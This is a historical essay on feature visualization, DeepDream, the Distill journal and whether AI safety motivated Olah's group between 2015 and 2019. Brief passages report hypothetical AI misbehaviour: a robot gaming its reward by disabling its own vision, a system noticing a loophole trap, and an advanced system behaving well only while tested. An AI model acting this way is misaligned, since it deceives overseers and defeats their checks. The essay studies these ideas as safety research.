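# Safety motivations behind feature visualization and the Distill school of interpretability, 2015 to 2019

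## Image networks, the people who studied them, and what "safety" could mean

Feature visualization is a technique for studying a trained neural network. A researcher chooses one part of the network and generates an image that makes that part respond strongly. The image is a clue to what the part detects, such as fur, a wheel, or a dog's ear. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the basic idea in 2009. Between 2015 and 2019, a small group at Google, some of whom later moved to OpenAI, made the images much clearer and used them to explore what image-recognition networks had learned. They published most of this work in Distill, an online journal that members of the group helped found.

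The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what a trained network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Chris Olah, the group's most prominent member, later co-founded Anthropic, which Olah describes on his website as an AI lab focused on the safety of large models. That later purpose does not establish that safety motivated the earlier work. The evidence for whether it did, and for what kind of safety the researchers had in mind, is what they wrote and when they wrote it.

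### A photograph of a Labrador inside InceptionV1

Nearly all the pictures come from a single network, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) named GoogLeNet in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It is also called InceptionV1. Given a photograph, it produces a score for each of 1,000 kinds of object. The network is small. The paper's layer-by-layer counts add up to about 6.8 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

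*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses a photograph of a Labrador retriever as an example. The photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. A layer is one stage of calculation, which turns the numbers from the stage before into a new set. InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights, but researchers usually use "layers" to mean its nine larger blocks, named mixed3a through mixed5b.

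Each layer contains many channels. A channel is one feature detector, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. At each position the network multiplies the numbers in a small patch by the channel's weights, adds up the results, and replaces any negative total with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the patch of numbers from the previous layer, $w$ the channel's weights, $b$ a constant that training also sets, and $a$ the activation. Because the weights are the same across the image, an ear at the top left of the photograph and an ear at the bottom right activate the same channel at different positions.

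In the layer mixed4d, a little past the middle of the network, the grid has shrunk to 14 by 14 positions, and there are 528 channels. Of these, 112 take their input from a single position in the grid, 288 from a patch of three by three and 64 from a patch of five by five. The last 64 use a pooled version of the layer below, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Combining patch sizes in one layer is the main idea of the Inception design. One channel at one position is a neuron, so mixed4d has 103,488 neurons. The 528 activations at one position form an activation vector, a numerical description of that part of the photograph.

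| Stage | Positions | Channels | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Class scores | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In deeper layers, the grid gets coarser, the number of channels grows, and the channels respond to different things. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found mostly textures and simple patterns in mixed3b. The middle layers had recognizable things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and mixed5b had features close to the final classes. For the Labrador, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found hidden-layer channels that seemed to respond to floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels, which appear to differ in the droop, length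 and surroundings of the ears they respond to.

After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 49 positions and combines the averages, using one more set of weights, into 1,000 numbers, one per class. These are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suggest reading it as the evidence for a class. A final step called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

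$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the Labrador logit is 12 and the golden retriever logit is 10, the network assigns Labrador $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability of golden retriever, whatever the other 998 logits are. The probability of Labrador can also rise without any new evidence for a Labrador, if the logits of other classes fall. So people who want to know what counts in favour of a class tend to work with its logit.

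A gradient measures how much one number would change if another changed slightly. If raising a floppy-ear activation by 0.1 raises the Labrador logit by 0.2, the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation is 2. A computer can find the gradients for every neuron, weight and pixel in one backward pass through the network. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the correct label, uses gradients to work out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over a very large number of images. Researchers studying a finished network keep the weights fixed. They use gradients with respect to pixels to find out how to change an image so that a chosen channel responds more, and gradients with respect to activations to estimate which detectors contributed to a decision.

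The labelled images came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted by the nouns they illustrate. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part used for the yearly contest, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class and one label per image. The organizers collected candidates from image search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. The labels are good, with five mistakes among the 1,500 test images that the organizers checked by hand.

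The choice of classes is more peculiar. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the contest has had 120 breeds since then. Very few classes depict people. The pictures that follow contain many dogs and dog parts, probably largely because of this choice of classes.

InceptionV1 won the classification contest in 2014. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The winning entry combined the predictions of seven versions of the network on 144 crops of each photograph, and it failed on 6.67% of the images. A single network with a single crop, which is closer to what the interpretability researchers examined, failed on 10.07%.

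Google's engineers chose the number of layers and the sizes of the patches, and the contest supplied the labels. The network learned to detect ears during training, without anyone writing a rule for it. The accuracy figures do not show that such detectors exist, or whether the network relies on the dog in a photo or on the lawn behind it.

They also conceal a weakness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one for GoogLeNet by changing each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction the gradient showed would increase the error.

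Nearly everything the group published calls for caution, because the pictures come from GoogLeNet, a network the researchers chose partly for being easy to interpret. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used it because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. They released code so that others could try the methods on other networks.

### The people and where they worked

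Olah has no undergraduate degree. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed him for its podcast in 2021, he dropped out of university, did machine learning research on his own, and then got an internship at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group.

Alexander Mordvintsev, also at Google, contributed many of the technical ideas. All the experiments in *Feature Visualization* ran on code that he started, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* grew out of demonstrations he built in 2015, according to its contribution notes. Ludwig Schubert worked with both of them on Lucid, the open-source software that came out of this code, and made the appendix that shows every channel of GoogLeNet. Shan Carter helped design the interactive diagrams and later wrote most of the 2019 article on activation atlases, which are maps of a layer's typical activation vectors.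 Mike Tyka (2015), Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson and Katherine Ye (2018), and Zan Armstrong (2019) each joined for one or two projects.

Two publications place Olah's move to OpenAI between March 2018 and March 2019. In March 2018 he and his co-authors thanked Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean for the supportive environment at Google Brain, and a post on Google's open-source blog, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), announced their article as the work of Google researchers. On 6 March 2019 he and Schubert signed OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019), which thanks Carter, Armstrong and Johnson as "our co-authors at Google". IQ.wiki, a secondary source, dates the move to 2018, which is consistent with both publications. The last major article of the period was therefore a joint product of two companies, and the people who had written the earlier ones were split between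 them.

Olah led the Clarity team at OpenAI. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the team's plans in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post he wrote after long exchanges with Olah.

### Three things people meant by safety

When these researchers gave safety as a reason for their work, the word could refer to quite different worries.

The most immediate safety concern was whether systems already in use were reliable and fair. A company that releases an image classifier wants to know whether the classifier will work on photographs unlike those in its training data, and whether it makes more mistakes about some people than about others. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens with the aims of building confidence about how networks will behave in the real world and detecting bias in them. It also gives scientific curiosity as a motive, which is unrelated to safety.

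A different concern was accidents, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines as unintended harm caused by mistakes in how people design or train a system. Its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. Such failures happen because the designers specified the wrong goal or trained the robot on too narrow a set of situations, not because someone attacked it. The authors said they supported work on fairness, privacy and security but were writing about another class of problem.

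"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Olah and Dario Amodei, both then at Google Brain, as joint first authors, so Olah was certainly thinking about accidents by 2016. But interpretability is not one of the five research problems the paper sets out. His authorship is evidence of an interest in safety, but it does not establish that he was making pictures of neurons for that reason.

The most distant worry concerned the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning whether a system with roughly the full range of human abilities would pursue what its developers intend. This case differs from the cleaning robot mainly in how capable the machine is. Such a capable system might learn a goal its developers did not want and behave well for as long as they were testing it. They would then learn little from watching its behaviour and would need some way of looking inside. Hubinger attributes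 views of this kind to Olah in a 2019 post, which appeared after most of the pictures had been published, but he warns that the post is his own interpretation. He also remarks that Olah's thoughts on the subject "haven't really been recorded previously".

These worries overlap. One of the five accident problems, a machine meeting conditions its training did not cover, is also an everyday question of reliability. Amodei, Olah and colleagues left superintelligent machines out of their argument because they thought such scenarios led to needless speculation, but they expected the same basic problems to matter more as AI grew more capable. Someone could therefore work on accidents in 2016 with AGI in mind and never mention it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends with the hope of "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". These three adjectives match the three worries fairly well, though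 the paper does not define them.

For each publication, it matters which of these its authors named, if any, and whether they did so in the work itself or only later. A reason published with the work shows what they were willing to tell colleagues at the time. One given years later may be just as sincere, but by then some of them were working on AI safety professionally.

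## DeepDream and the first reasons given for looking inside, 2015 to 2016

Olah gave reasons for studying the inside of networks in *Visualizing Representations*, an essay dated 16 January 2015, five months before he and his colleagues published their first synthetic images. The essay is about turning the numbers inside a network into maps that people can read. He had done most of the work behind it during his internship at Google.

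### The network as a telescope

A layer's activations for one input are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If a layer has only two or three neurons, a researcher can plot the points and see how the layer separates the classes. Useful networks have far more neurons per layer, so Olah used dimensionality reduction, which maps the points to two dimensions while preserving some of the relationships between them. The method he used most, t-SNE, tries to keep each point close to its original neighbours. The axes of the resulting map have no meaning, so a researcher can interpret only how close the points are to each other.

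Olah was surprised that one of these maps grouped sentences mostly by their first word. The map showed vectors from a system built by Ilya Sutskever and colleagues, which condensed an English sentence into a single vector and then produced a French translation from it. Olah suggested that the system might need the first word most because it was about to write the start of the translation, or that the first word might be the hardest to translate because there were no earlier words to help. He left the question open, but noted that Sutskever's team later got better results by reversing the order of the English words.

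Olah also wanted to compare whole networks. This is awkward because two networks can organize their data identically but have their neurons in a different order. He therefore recorded only the distances between inputs:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert h(x_i) - h(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the activation vector for input $x_i$. Swapping neurons or rotating the whole space leaves every distance unchanged. Each network's table of distances can then be plotted as one point on another map, where networks that organize the data similarly lie close together. Olah imagined researchers watching a network move across this map during training and adjusting the settings if it moved towards networks that had failed before.

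The essay mainly compares a neural network to a telescope. An astronomer looking through a telescope learns something about the instrument but more about the stars. Similarly, a map of Wikipedia articles made with a neural network showed what Wikipedia covers, with large regions for sports, music, films, species and science. Flaws in the network show up like a scratch on a lens, and Olah thought most of what people learn about networks this way comes from unexpected behaviour or from comparing one network with another. Hubinger later quoted this passage in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* to explain microscope AI, the proposal to use a model for the knowledge people can read out of it.

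In 2015, Olah wrote that he worried people would leave whole kinds of data to computers because they could not understand the data themselves. He hoped that good interfaces would make AI "a cognitive tool that extends the human mind". He did not argue that an opaque network might cause harm. He treated even gender bias in the essay as something to study. He computed which words lay furthest in the direction from "woman" to "man" and found words about the military, leadership and sports. Words about reproduction, romance and healthcare lay in the opposite direction. He thought these lists reflected culture and hoped sociologists would find the method useful.

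He also answered people who wanted to replace neural networks with simpler models. He argued that if a model people fully understood could recognize objects, people would already understand how to recognize objects. This argument, which he did not offer as a proof, explains why he preferred to study the networks that worked.

### Bananas, dumbbells and DeepDream

The first synthetic images appeared on Google's research blog on 18 June 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with an image of random noise, chose a class such as banana, and gradually changed the pixels to make the network classify the image more strongly as a banana. This did not work well by itself, but the bananas became recognizable when the researchers also required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as neighbouring pixels having related values. That month, Jason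 Yosinski and colleagues released a tool based on the same idea, and their paper *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes several constraints of their own for making the images clearer.

Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that such pictures help engineers check whether a network has learned what matters from its training examples, as they hope it will. A fork, for instance, needs a handle and two to four tines but can be any colour. Engineers can look at the image the network associates with "fork" to see whether it has learned this.

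The same check revealed a mistake with dumbbells, which the network generated with muscular arms attached. "Inceptionism" suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it, and said that visualization could help correct such "training mishaps".

An accuracy test could easily miss this fault if its photographs also showed people lifting the dumbbells. But the explanation for the fault was a guess. Confirming it would require counting the arms in the training photographs, or showing the network dumbbells lying on a floor and seeing whether its score falls. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report doing either, or retraining the network to remove the arms.

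The procedure behind DeepDream differs in one step. The user starts with an ordinary photograph and picks a layer instead of a class, and the computer then strengthens whatever that layer already detects. One way to write this goal is to maximize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2$$

where the $a_i$ are the layer's activations. The gradient of this sum with respect to each activation is the activation itself, so the detectors that already respond most strongly get the largest push. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the computer changes the pixels to make it more bird-like. The bird detectors then respond more strongly on the next pass, and after many passes there is a detailed bird in the sky.

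Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced whole objects. Animals filled the clouds because the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals. In other photographs, towers and pagodas tended to appear along horizons, and rocks turned into buildings. The researchers could produce an endless stream of new images, even from pure noise, by repeating the procedure and zooming in slightly after each round.

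People liked the pictures immediately. The Hacker News thread *Inceptionism* (2015) received 797 points, and press coverage included Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing*. Vincent Vanhoucke, a colleague at Google, said the office had turned some of the images into giant posters. He also said he had never understood why people singled out neural networks as black boxes, since any model complex enough for a real task was just as opaque.

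On 1 July, two weeks after the first post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in *DeepDream*. Anyone with some programming experience could now supply a photograph, choose the layers to enhance, and set the number of rounds and the amount of zoom. They asked people to tag their results #deepdream. Looking back for Google in 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan wrote that the release had grown into "a small art movement".

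The June post ends with possible uses of the technique. Olah and his co-authors hoped it would help them understand how networks classify images, improve network designs, and check what a network had learned during training. They also wondered whether networks could become a tool for artists. Checking what a network has learned is close to what Olah later called auditing and offered as a safety measure, but the 2015 post presented it as ordinary engineering.

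### Checkerboards in generated images

In October 2016, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah explained in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* why many images generated by neural networks had a faint checkerboard pattern, especially in areas of strong colour. The cause was deconvolution, an operation networks use to build a large image from a small grid of numbers.

Deconvolution uses each number in the small grid to paint a patch of the larger one. The filter's weights determine the pattern of the patch, and where patches overlap, their values add up. Georgia Tech lecture slides by Dhruv Batra show this in one dimension. Two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each paint a patch three cells wide with the weights $x, y, z$, and the second patch starts two cells after the first:

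$$(ax,\;\; ay,\;\; az + bx,\;\; by,\;\; bz)$$

The middle cell receives two contributions and the others receive one. In a longer row, the number of contributions away from the edges alternates between two and one. In an image the same thing happens both across and down, so the counts multiply:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Some pixels therefore receive four times as many contributions as others. Contributions are uneven whenever the width of the patch is not a multiple of the spacing between patches. A network could learn weights that even out the difference, but Odena and colleagues found that networks have difficulty doing so completely, and that several such layers in a row often make the pattern worse. Strong colours are affected most because a network can produce the average colour by adding a constant everywhere,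 while the deconvolution has to supply more the further a colour is from that average.

Choosing a patch width that is a multiple of the spacing, such as four with a spacing of two, gives every interior pixel the same number of contributions. This helps, but the learned weights can still produce a pattern. "Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts" favours splitting the operation in two. The network first enlarges the grid by copying each number into the neighbouring cells, then applies an ordinary filter at every position.

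They tested this on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the images had patterns at two scales. With deconvolution in only the last layer, one scale remained, and with none the patterns disappeared. The same differences appeared before training, when the weights were random, which is good evidence that the design of the layers causes the pattern. The fix also worked on networks that redraw photographs in the style of a painting. The article shows example images but doesn't measure their quality. In a small independent comparison, the GitHub project *gan resize convolution*, the fix also reduced the artifacts, but the difference became less obvious as training continued.

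The explanation also applied to DeepDream. Computing gradients backwards through a filter layer is a deconvolution, so the gradients used to change the pixels can contain a checkerboard too. DeepDream reduces the checkerboard by shifting the image slightly at each step, so the patterns partly cancel out. Olah ran it with and without the shifts, and the artifacts were severe without them.

Uneven gradients mean that some pixels influence the network's output much more than their neighbours, for no good reason. Odena and colleagues suggested that this might make adversarial examples worse, since a small change to those few pixels could have a large effect. They said they had not investigated the idea. This is the article's only connection to a safety problem.

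Three years later, some readers of Hubinger's post worried that interpretability would speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Olah replied in the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* that the checkerboard article was the best candidate so far for a capabilities success from this approach. He found it striking that the gain was less about a traditional benchmark and more about getting models to do what people intended. But the researchers made the discovery by looking closely at the images that networks produced and working out the arithmetic of one operation, with little help from pictures of neurons.

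### One line in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Olah was also working on AI accidents. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), dated 21 June, announced a paper he had written with Amodei and others, and credited Google Brain researchers with leading it. The next day, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented the paper's five research problems on the same Google blog that had published the dumbbell images. He did not mention visualization or transparency in the post.

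The paper links the two activities in one line near the end. Amodei and colleagues listed other concerns that overlap with accidents, including privacy, fairness, security and transparency. Under transparency, they asked how people can understand what complicated machine learning systems are doing, and they cited four works. Two were Olah's own, the January 2015 essay and "Inceptionism". The other two, by Yosinski and colleagues and by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, were also about visualizing networks. So by June 2016, Olah and his co-authors considered this kind of work relevant to safety in a broad sense, and they called research on the listed topics urgent and promising.

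"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not propose feature visualization as a solution to any of its five problems. It discusses "goal transparency", but by this it means that an observer should be able to infer an agent's goal from its actions. To catch a system that cheats on its assigned goal, the paper proposes leaving deliberate loopholes and watching whether the system uses them, and it warns that a capable system might recognize the trap. It does not suggest examining the system's internals as well, though that would be an obvious complement. The DeepDream images of dumbbells with arms attached would have suited the problem of unfamiliar conditions, which the paper illustrates with speech recognizers that learn from clean recordings and then make confident mistakes on noisy ones.

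The visualization work does not link back to the safety work. The checkerboard article appeared four months after the safety paper but does not cite it. The two 2015 texts came out too early to cite it, but a safety argument for transparency was already in print. In 2013, MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from very advanced AI, published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. It quoted earlier researchers who thought the opacity of neural networks hindered their use where failures could injure or kill people, and added that deep learning tended to have the same problem.

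A month before the safety paper, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich also argued for understanding AI systems, in *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (2016). He gave trust as the first reason, and listed self-driving cars, surgical robots and weapons among the applications that needed it. His other reasons were cooperation between people and machines, cooperation among machines, and software engineering. The reasons in "Inceptionism" are closest to software engineering.

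## The founding of Distill in 2017 and its research-debt argument

The checkerboard article was one of the first papers in Distill, a web journal that Olah and Carter ran informally for several months before officially launching it on 20 March 2017. That day, Olah said he would stop writing deep learning articles for his personal website, where they had received more than two million views.

His reasons were largely personal. He thought his main contribution to the field was that he understood machine learning and could also draw. About a year earlier, he had begun to worry that explaining other people's discoveries was less valuable than making his own, and his answer to that worry became the argument for the journal. He also disliked how a personal blog gives its owner most of the credit for joint work, and he wanted room to write about unrelated subjects such as animal welfare.

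### The arithmetic of research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), published two days after the launch, compares learning a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. People tend to be proud of the climb, but the paper argues that much of it is unnecessary. Programmers take on technical debt when they write code quickly and leave a mess for whoever works on it next. Researchers do something similar when they publish a result and move on without explaining it well. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah's examples of this debt included poor explanations, bad notation, and important ideas that nobody has fully developed.

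Olah and Carter used the term "interpretive labor" for the effort that goes into explaining and understanding an idea. An author can do more of this work so that readers have to do less. If an author spends ten extra hours on an article and saves each of 100 readers one hour, the field gains 90 hours. The extra work saves time overall with any audience of more than ten. Olah's blog posts had over 100,000 readers on average, so saving each reader one second would save about 28 hours in total.

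The essay applies the same reasoning to a field of $N$ people who all try to understand each other's work. Each person spends $a$ hours explaining their own ideas and $b$ hours understanding each colleague's, for a total of

$$a + b(N-1)$$

Olah and Carter wrote this as $O(a + bN)$, a notation for how fast a quantity grows. For a whole field of $N$ people, the total is $aN + bN(N-1)$. The first term, the time spent explaining, grows in proportion to $N$, while the second, the time spent understanding, grows roughly with $N^2$.

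This is why they expected fields to fragment. Suppose each researcher can spare 500 hours a year, with $a = 20$ and $b = 5$. The field can grow to 97 people, since $20 + 5 \times 96 = 500$. Beyond that, nobody can keep up with everyone, so people specialize and stop following each other's work. If everyone spends ten more hours explaining and this cuts the time to understand each colleague from five hours to four, each person in the 97-person field needs only 414 hours. The field can then grow to 118 people.

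The model is a simplification, since nobody in a field of thousands reads everything, and Olah and Carter did not measure $a$ or $b$ for any real field. But exact values are not needed for the basic point that when many people read a piece of work, small improvements in its clarity are worth a lot of the author's time.

The problem is that an author has to spend ten hours on a clearer explanation to save other people a hundred. Olah and Carter considered whether researchers want their work to look difficult, but did not think this was the main reason for bad explanations. In their experience, good researchers mostly found that explaining took too much time away from getting new results. Many people wanted to do explanatory work, they wrote, but had no career path, few role models and nowhere to learn, because other researchers did not regard it as a real contribution.

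Olah and Carter wanted "research distiller" to become a recognized role, like theorist or experimentalist. They thought there were too many ideas for one person to refine in a textbook. They also thought researchers could not hand the work to people with less expertise, because explaining an idea well often changes it and can take as much understanding as discovering it.

"Research Debt" is about people understanding each other's ideas. Understanding what a trained network has learned is a different problem, although clear diagrams help with both. The essay does not mention AI safety.

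### The launch and the reasons its backers gave

Olah and Carter planned a journal, a set of tools for making interactive articles, and a prize. In one early article, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson explained t-SNE, the mapping method Olah had used in 2015. Readers can adjust its settings with sliders and see how the map changes. Peer review took place on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the reviews became public when an article appeared. Readers could then report errors there. Distill warned authors that an article often takes more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

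The prize had an initial fund of $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind, and the Open Philanthropy Project. Distill planned annual awards of $10,000 each for clear explanations of machine learning, whether or not the journal had published them. The prize was legally separate from the journal.

Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, a research group set up by Y Combinator, each announced *Distill* in a post. None of the four gave safety as a reason. For Google, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that science is about human understanding as well as new results, and that people who made interactive explanations were missing out on academic credit. Brockman and Karpathy (2017) wrote that OpenAI supported excellent communication of results. DeepMind's Mohamed and King (2017) added that clear communication helps to advance the state of the art, which is a reason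 to expect faster progress in AI but not necessarily safer AI.

Nielsen (2017), writing for YC Research, described a medium in which readers could change a working model and test their own hypotheses. He came closest to discussing safety at the end, where he said he was excited by Distill's connections to "humane AI" but did not explain what he meant.

Distill said more directly on its website that machine learning techniques should be transparent "so we can understand and safely control how they work". Its editors have changed the page since 2021, so this sentence may not date from the launch, although it goes on to describe what Distill "will" do, which suggests that it is early. The sentence does not specify a danger and could refer to unreliable products, accidents, or AGI.

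Only one backer, Open Philanthropy, gave reasons clearly about risks from advanced AI. It contributed $25,000 in March 2017 as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, as recorded publicly in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. It expected that a culture of thoroughly understanding machine learning systems would make undesirable side effects less likely. It also hoped to meet researchers who could think and write clearly about these systems, because it thought they might be more open to considering the risks of advanced AI.

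Open Philanthropy also thought clear explanations could make machine learning more interpretable over time and so help reduce those risks, but it wrote that this "was not a major consideration". It estimated that without its money, the prize had a 60% chance of going ahead at the same quality, a 30% chance of going ahead at lower quality, and a 10% chance of not happening.

These were one funder's reasons for supporting a prize separate from the journal, so they do not show why Olah and Carter founded Distill. But Distill staff reviewed the grant page before Open Philanthropy published it, so they knew that this funder connected their work with AI risk. Olah also recalled an older personal connection in his interview with 80,000 Hours, a dinner in 2012 or 2013 with Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, though they discussed 3D printers.

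### The journal as an adapter

In 2019, Hubinger described a more ambitious purpose in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He wrote that Olah wanted to change what machine learning researchers work on. Most of them made progress by trial and error and judged it by scores on standard tests. Olah wanted a field where researchers would improve models by first understanding why they worked, and where many people would simply catalogue what existing models had learned.

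According to Hubinger, Olah thought researchers might join such a field because they could do useful work without the computing power needed to train the largest models, many easy discoveries were left to make, and the work resembled traditional science, which some people would find motivating. Olah also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated networks of cells or proteins.

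But people would need to make a living from this work. Universities hired and promoted machine learning researchers mainly for conference papers, which usually had to report a record score on a benchmark. Hubinger wrote that Olah had founded Distill as an "adapter" between this system and the new kind of research. Researchers could publish a visualization of a network in a peer-reviewed, citable journal and list it as an ordinary publication.

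Olah commented on the post that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". That supports Hubinger's account of what Olah believed in 2019, but does not establish what he intended in 2017. He also credited many of the ideas to a community "loosely clustered around Distill", and warned that not everyone in it shared his views on safety.

Distill's founders intended it from the beginning to be an adapter between traditional and online scientific publishing. In their launch post, Carter and Olah complained that interactive work did not count as a "real academic contribution", and "Research Debt" called for careers for people who explain research. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), the editors described the journal as such an adapter and said they had wanted to support explanations, interactive articles and visualizations.

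The founding texts do not contain the rest of the 2019 account, in which the journal would help shift machine learning towards understanding models and thereby make AGI safer. Most of the early articles explained methods such as t-SNE. In one, Carter and colleagues examined a trained network that generates handwriting, so Distill included some interpretability work from the start, but the launch posts treated interpretability as one kind of explanation among several.

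Olah may have had the larger plan in mind without publishing it, since he had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" nine months before the launch. But in 2021, when he explained the idea behind Distill to 80,000 Hours, whose audience had a strong interest in AI risk, he again talked about academic rewards for explanations and visualizations and did not mention safety. It seems most likely that the founders wanted to give unusual work academic credit, and that Olah later saw how the journal could serve a strategy for safety.

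Distill published work on AI safety, including "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, which ML Anthology's *Distill 2019* lists among that year's papers.

### Complaints about fairness and independence

Some of the first criticism of Distill was about who would benefit. *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research* (Mullenbach, 2017), published the week of the launch, discussed a worry that authors could "steal" citations by explaining a result better than its discoverers had. Companies could also afford to hire staff to explain and illustrate research, but few university groups could. Mullenbach liked the journal but thought the growing gap in resources could limit what academics could contribute.

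A blog post that May, *Distill: Is This What Journals Should Look Like?* (2017), praised the interactive diagrams. Its author also tested whether libraries could preserve them, and found that they still worked offline because the browser had already downloaded everything they needed. But a browser can run only small models, so the author doubted that the format would suit large parts of machine learning. The author also asked who was paying for the journal, and whether support from Google and Y Combinator could affect its editorial independence.

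The harshest criticism came 15 months after the launch. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson counted 26 authors across ten articles, of whom 21 were Google employees and 12 were editors of the journal. These figures must count bylines rather than people, since Olah accounted for six of the twelve editors and Carter for five. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but Anderson, whose emails to the editors went unanswered, found no record of it as an independent legal entity and noted that Google owned its web address.

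Having editors as authors was a serious problem for this plan, though it does not make the articles wrong. Distill could help someone's career only if hiring committees regarded it as a proper journal, and Anderson was describing something closer to a company magazine.

Two months later, *Distill Update 2018* (Distill, 2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, though the journal had published only 12 papers. The editors acknowledged that conflicts of interest were common, because few people did this kind of work and many of them knew each other. They introduced a procedure for bringing in outside editors.

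They also ended their policy of helping authors improve their articles, which had taken 20 to 80 hours of volunteer time per article. They had not yet awarded the prize. It had attracted 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long, and they had no good way to judge them. They hoped to choose winners by Thanksgiving, but Distill's page for the prize does not list any.

### The 2021 hiatus and what came after

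On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break, which later became indefinite. In a statement that Olah drafted with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam, they said they no longer believed Distill worked as an adapter. Open-minded institutions gave people credit for good work wherever it appeared, while a journal like Distill did not persuade conservative ones. Olah told 80,000 Hours that few institutions were in between, so the journal rarely made a difference.

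The editors had also been wrong about why so few people wrote such articles. "Research Debt" had blamed a lack of support, but they now thought the main obstacle was the effort required, along with the need for both scientific and design skills. Olah said that a tutorial might take five times as much work as an ordinary paper, so treating the two as equal would not persuade many people to write one. Most of those who did were already strongly motivated. The AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan had made a similar point in a review of Hubinger's post, judging that writing for Distill still took too much effort for the reward.

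The research-debt calculation still holds. If an article takes its authors 100 hours and its editors another 50, 100,000 readers make up that time by saving about five and a half seconds each. But the benefit goes to the readers, and the journal had no way to pass enough of it back to its authors and editors.

The volunteers were burnt out. They had to advise authors closely and then decide whether to reject their articles. They also wanted to publish their own work in a journal that was supposed to be independent of them. They had turned down several articles by editors, despite considering the articles valuable, partly because of how publishing them would look. They worried, too, that Distill's existence was discouraging others from starting something better.

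The editors expected most authors to self-publish in future. Distill's article template is free to use, and David Ha and colleagues had already used it to publish research on standalone websites. The editors also suggested VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI. Olah's own group chose to self-publish. From December 2021, interpretability researchers at Anthropic published their work on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

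## Feature visualization in 2017: how the pictures are made and why

On 7 November 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in Distill, which had launched less than eight months earlier. The paper gives a full account of how to picture the detectors inside a network. Its method starts from random noise and usually targets a single detector, whereas DeepDream exaggerated whatever a layer already found in a photograph.

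### Following the gradient

The computer runs the image through the trained network, finds the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to every pixel, and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this on the updated image hundreds or thousands of times.

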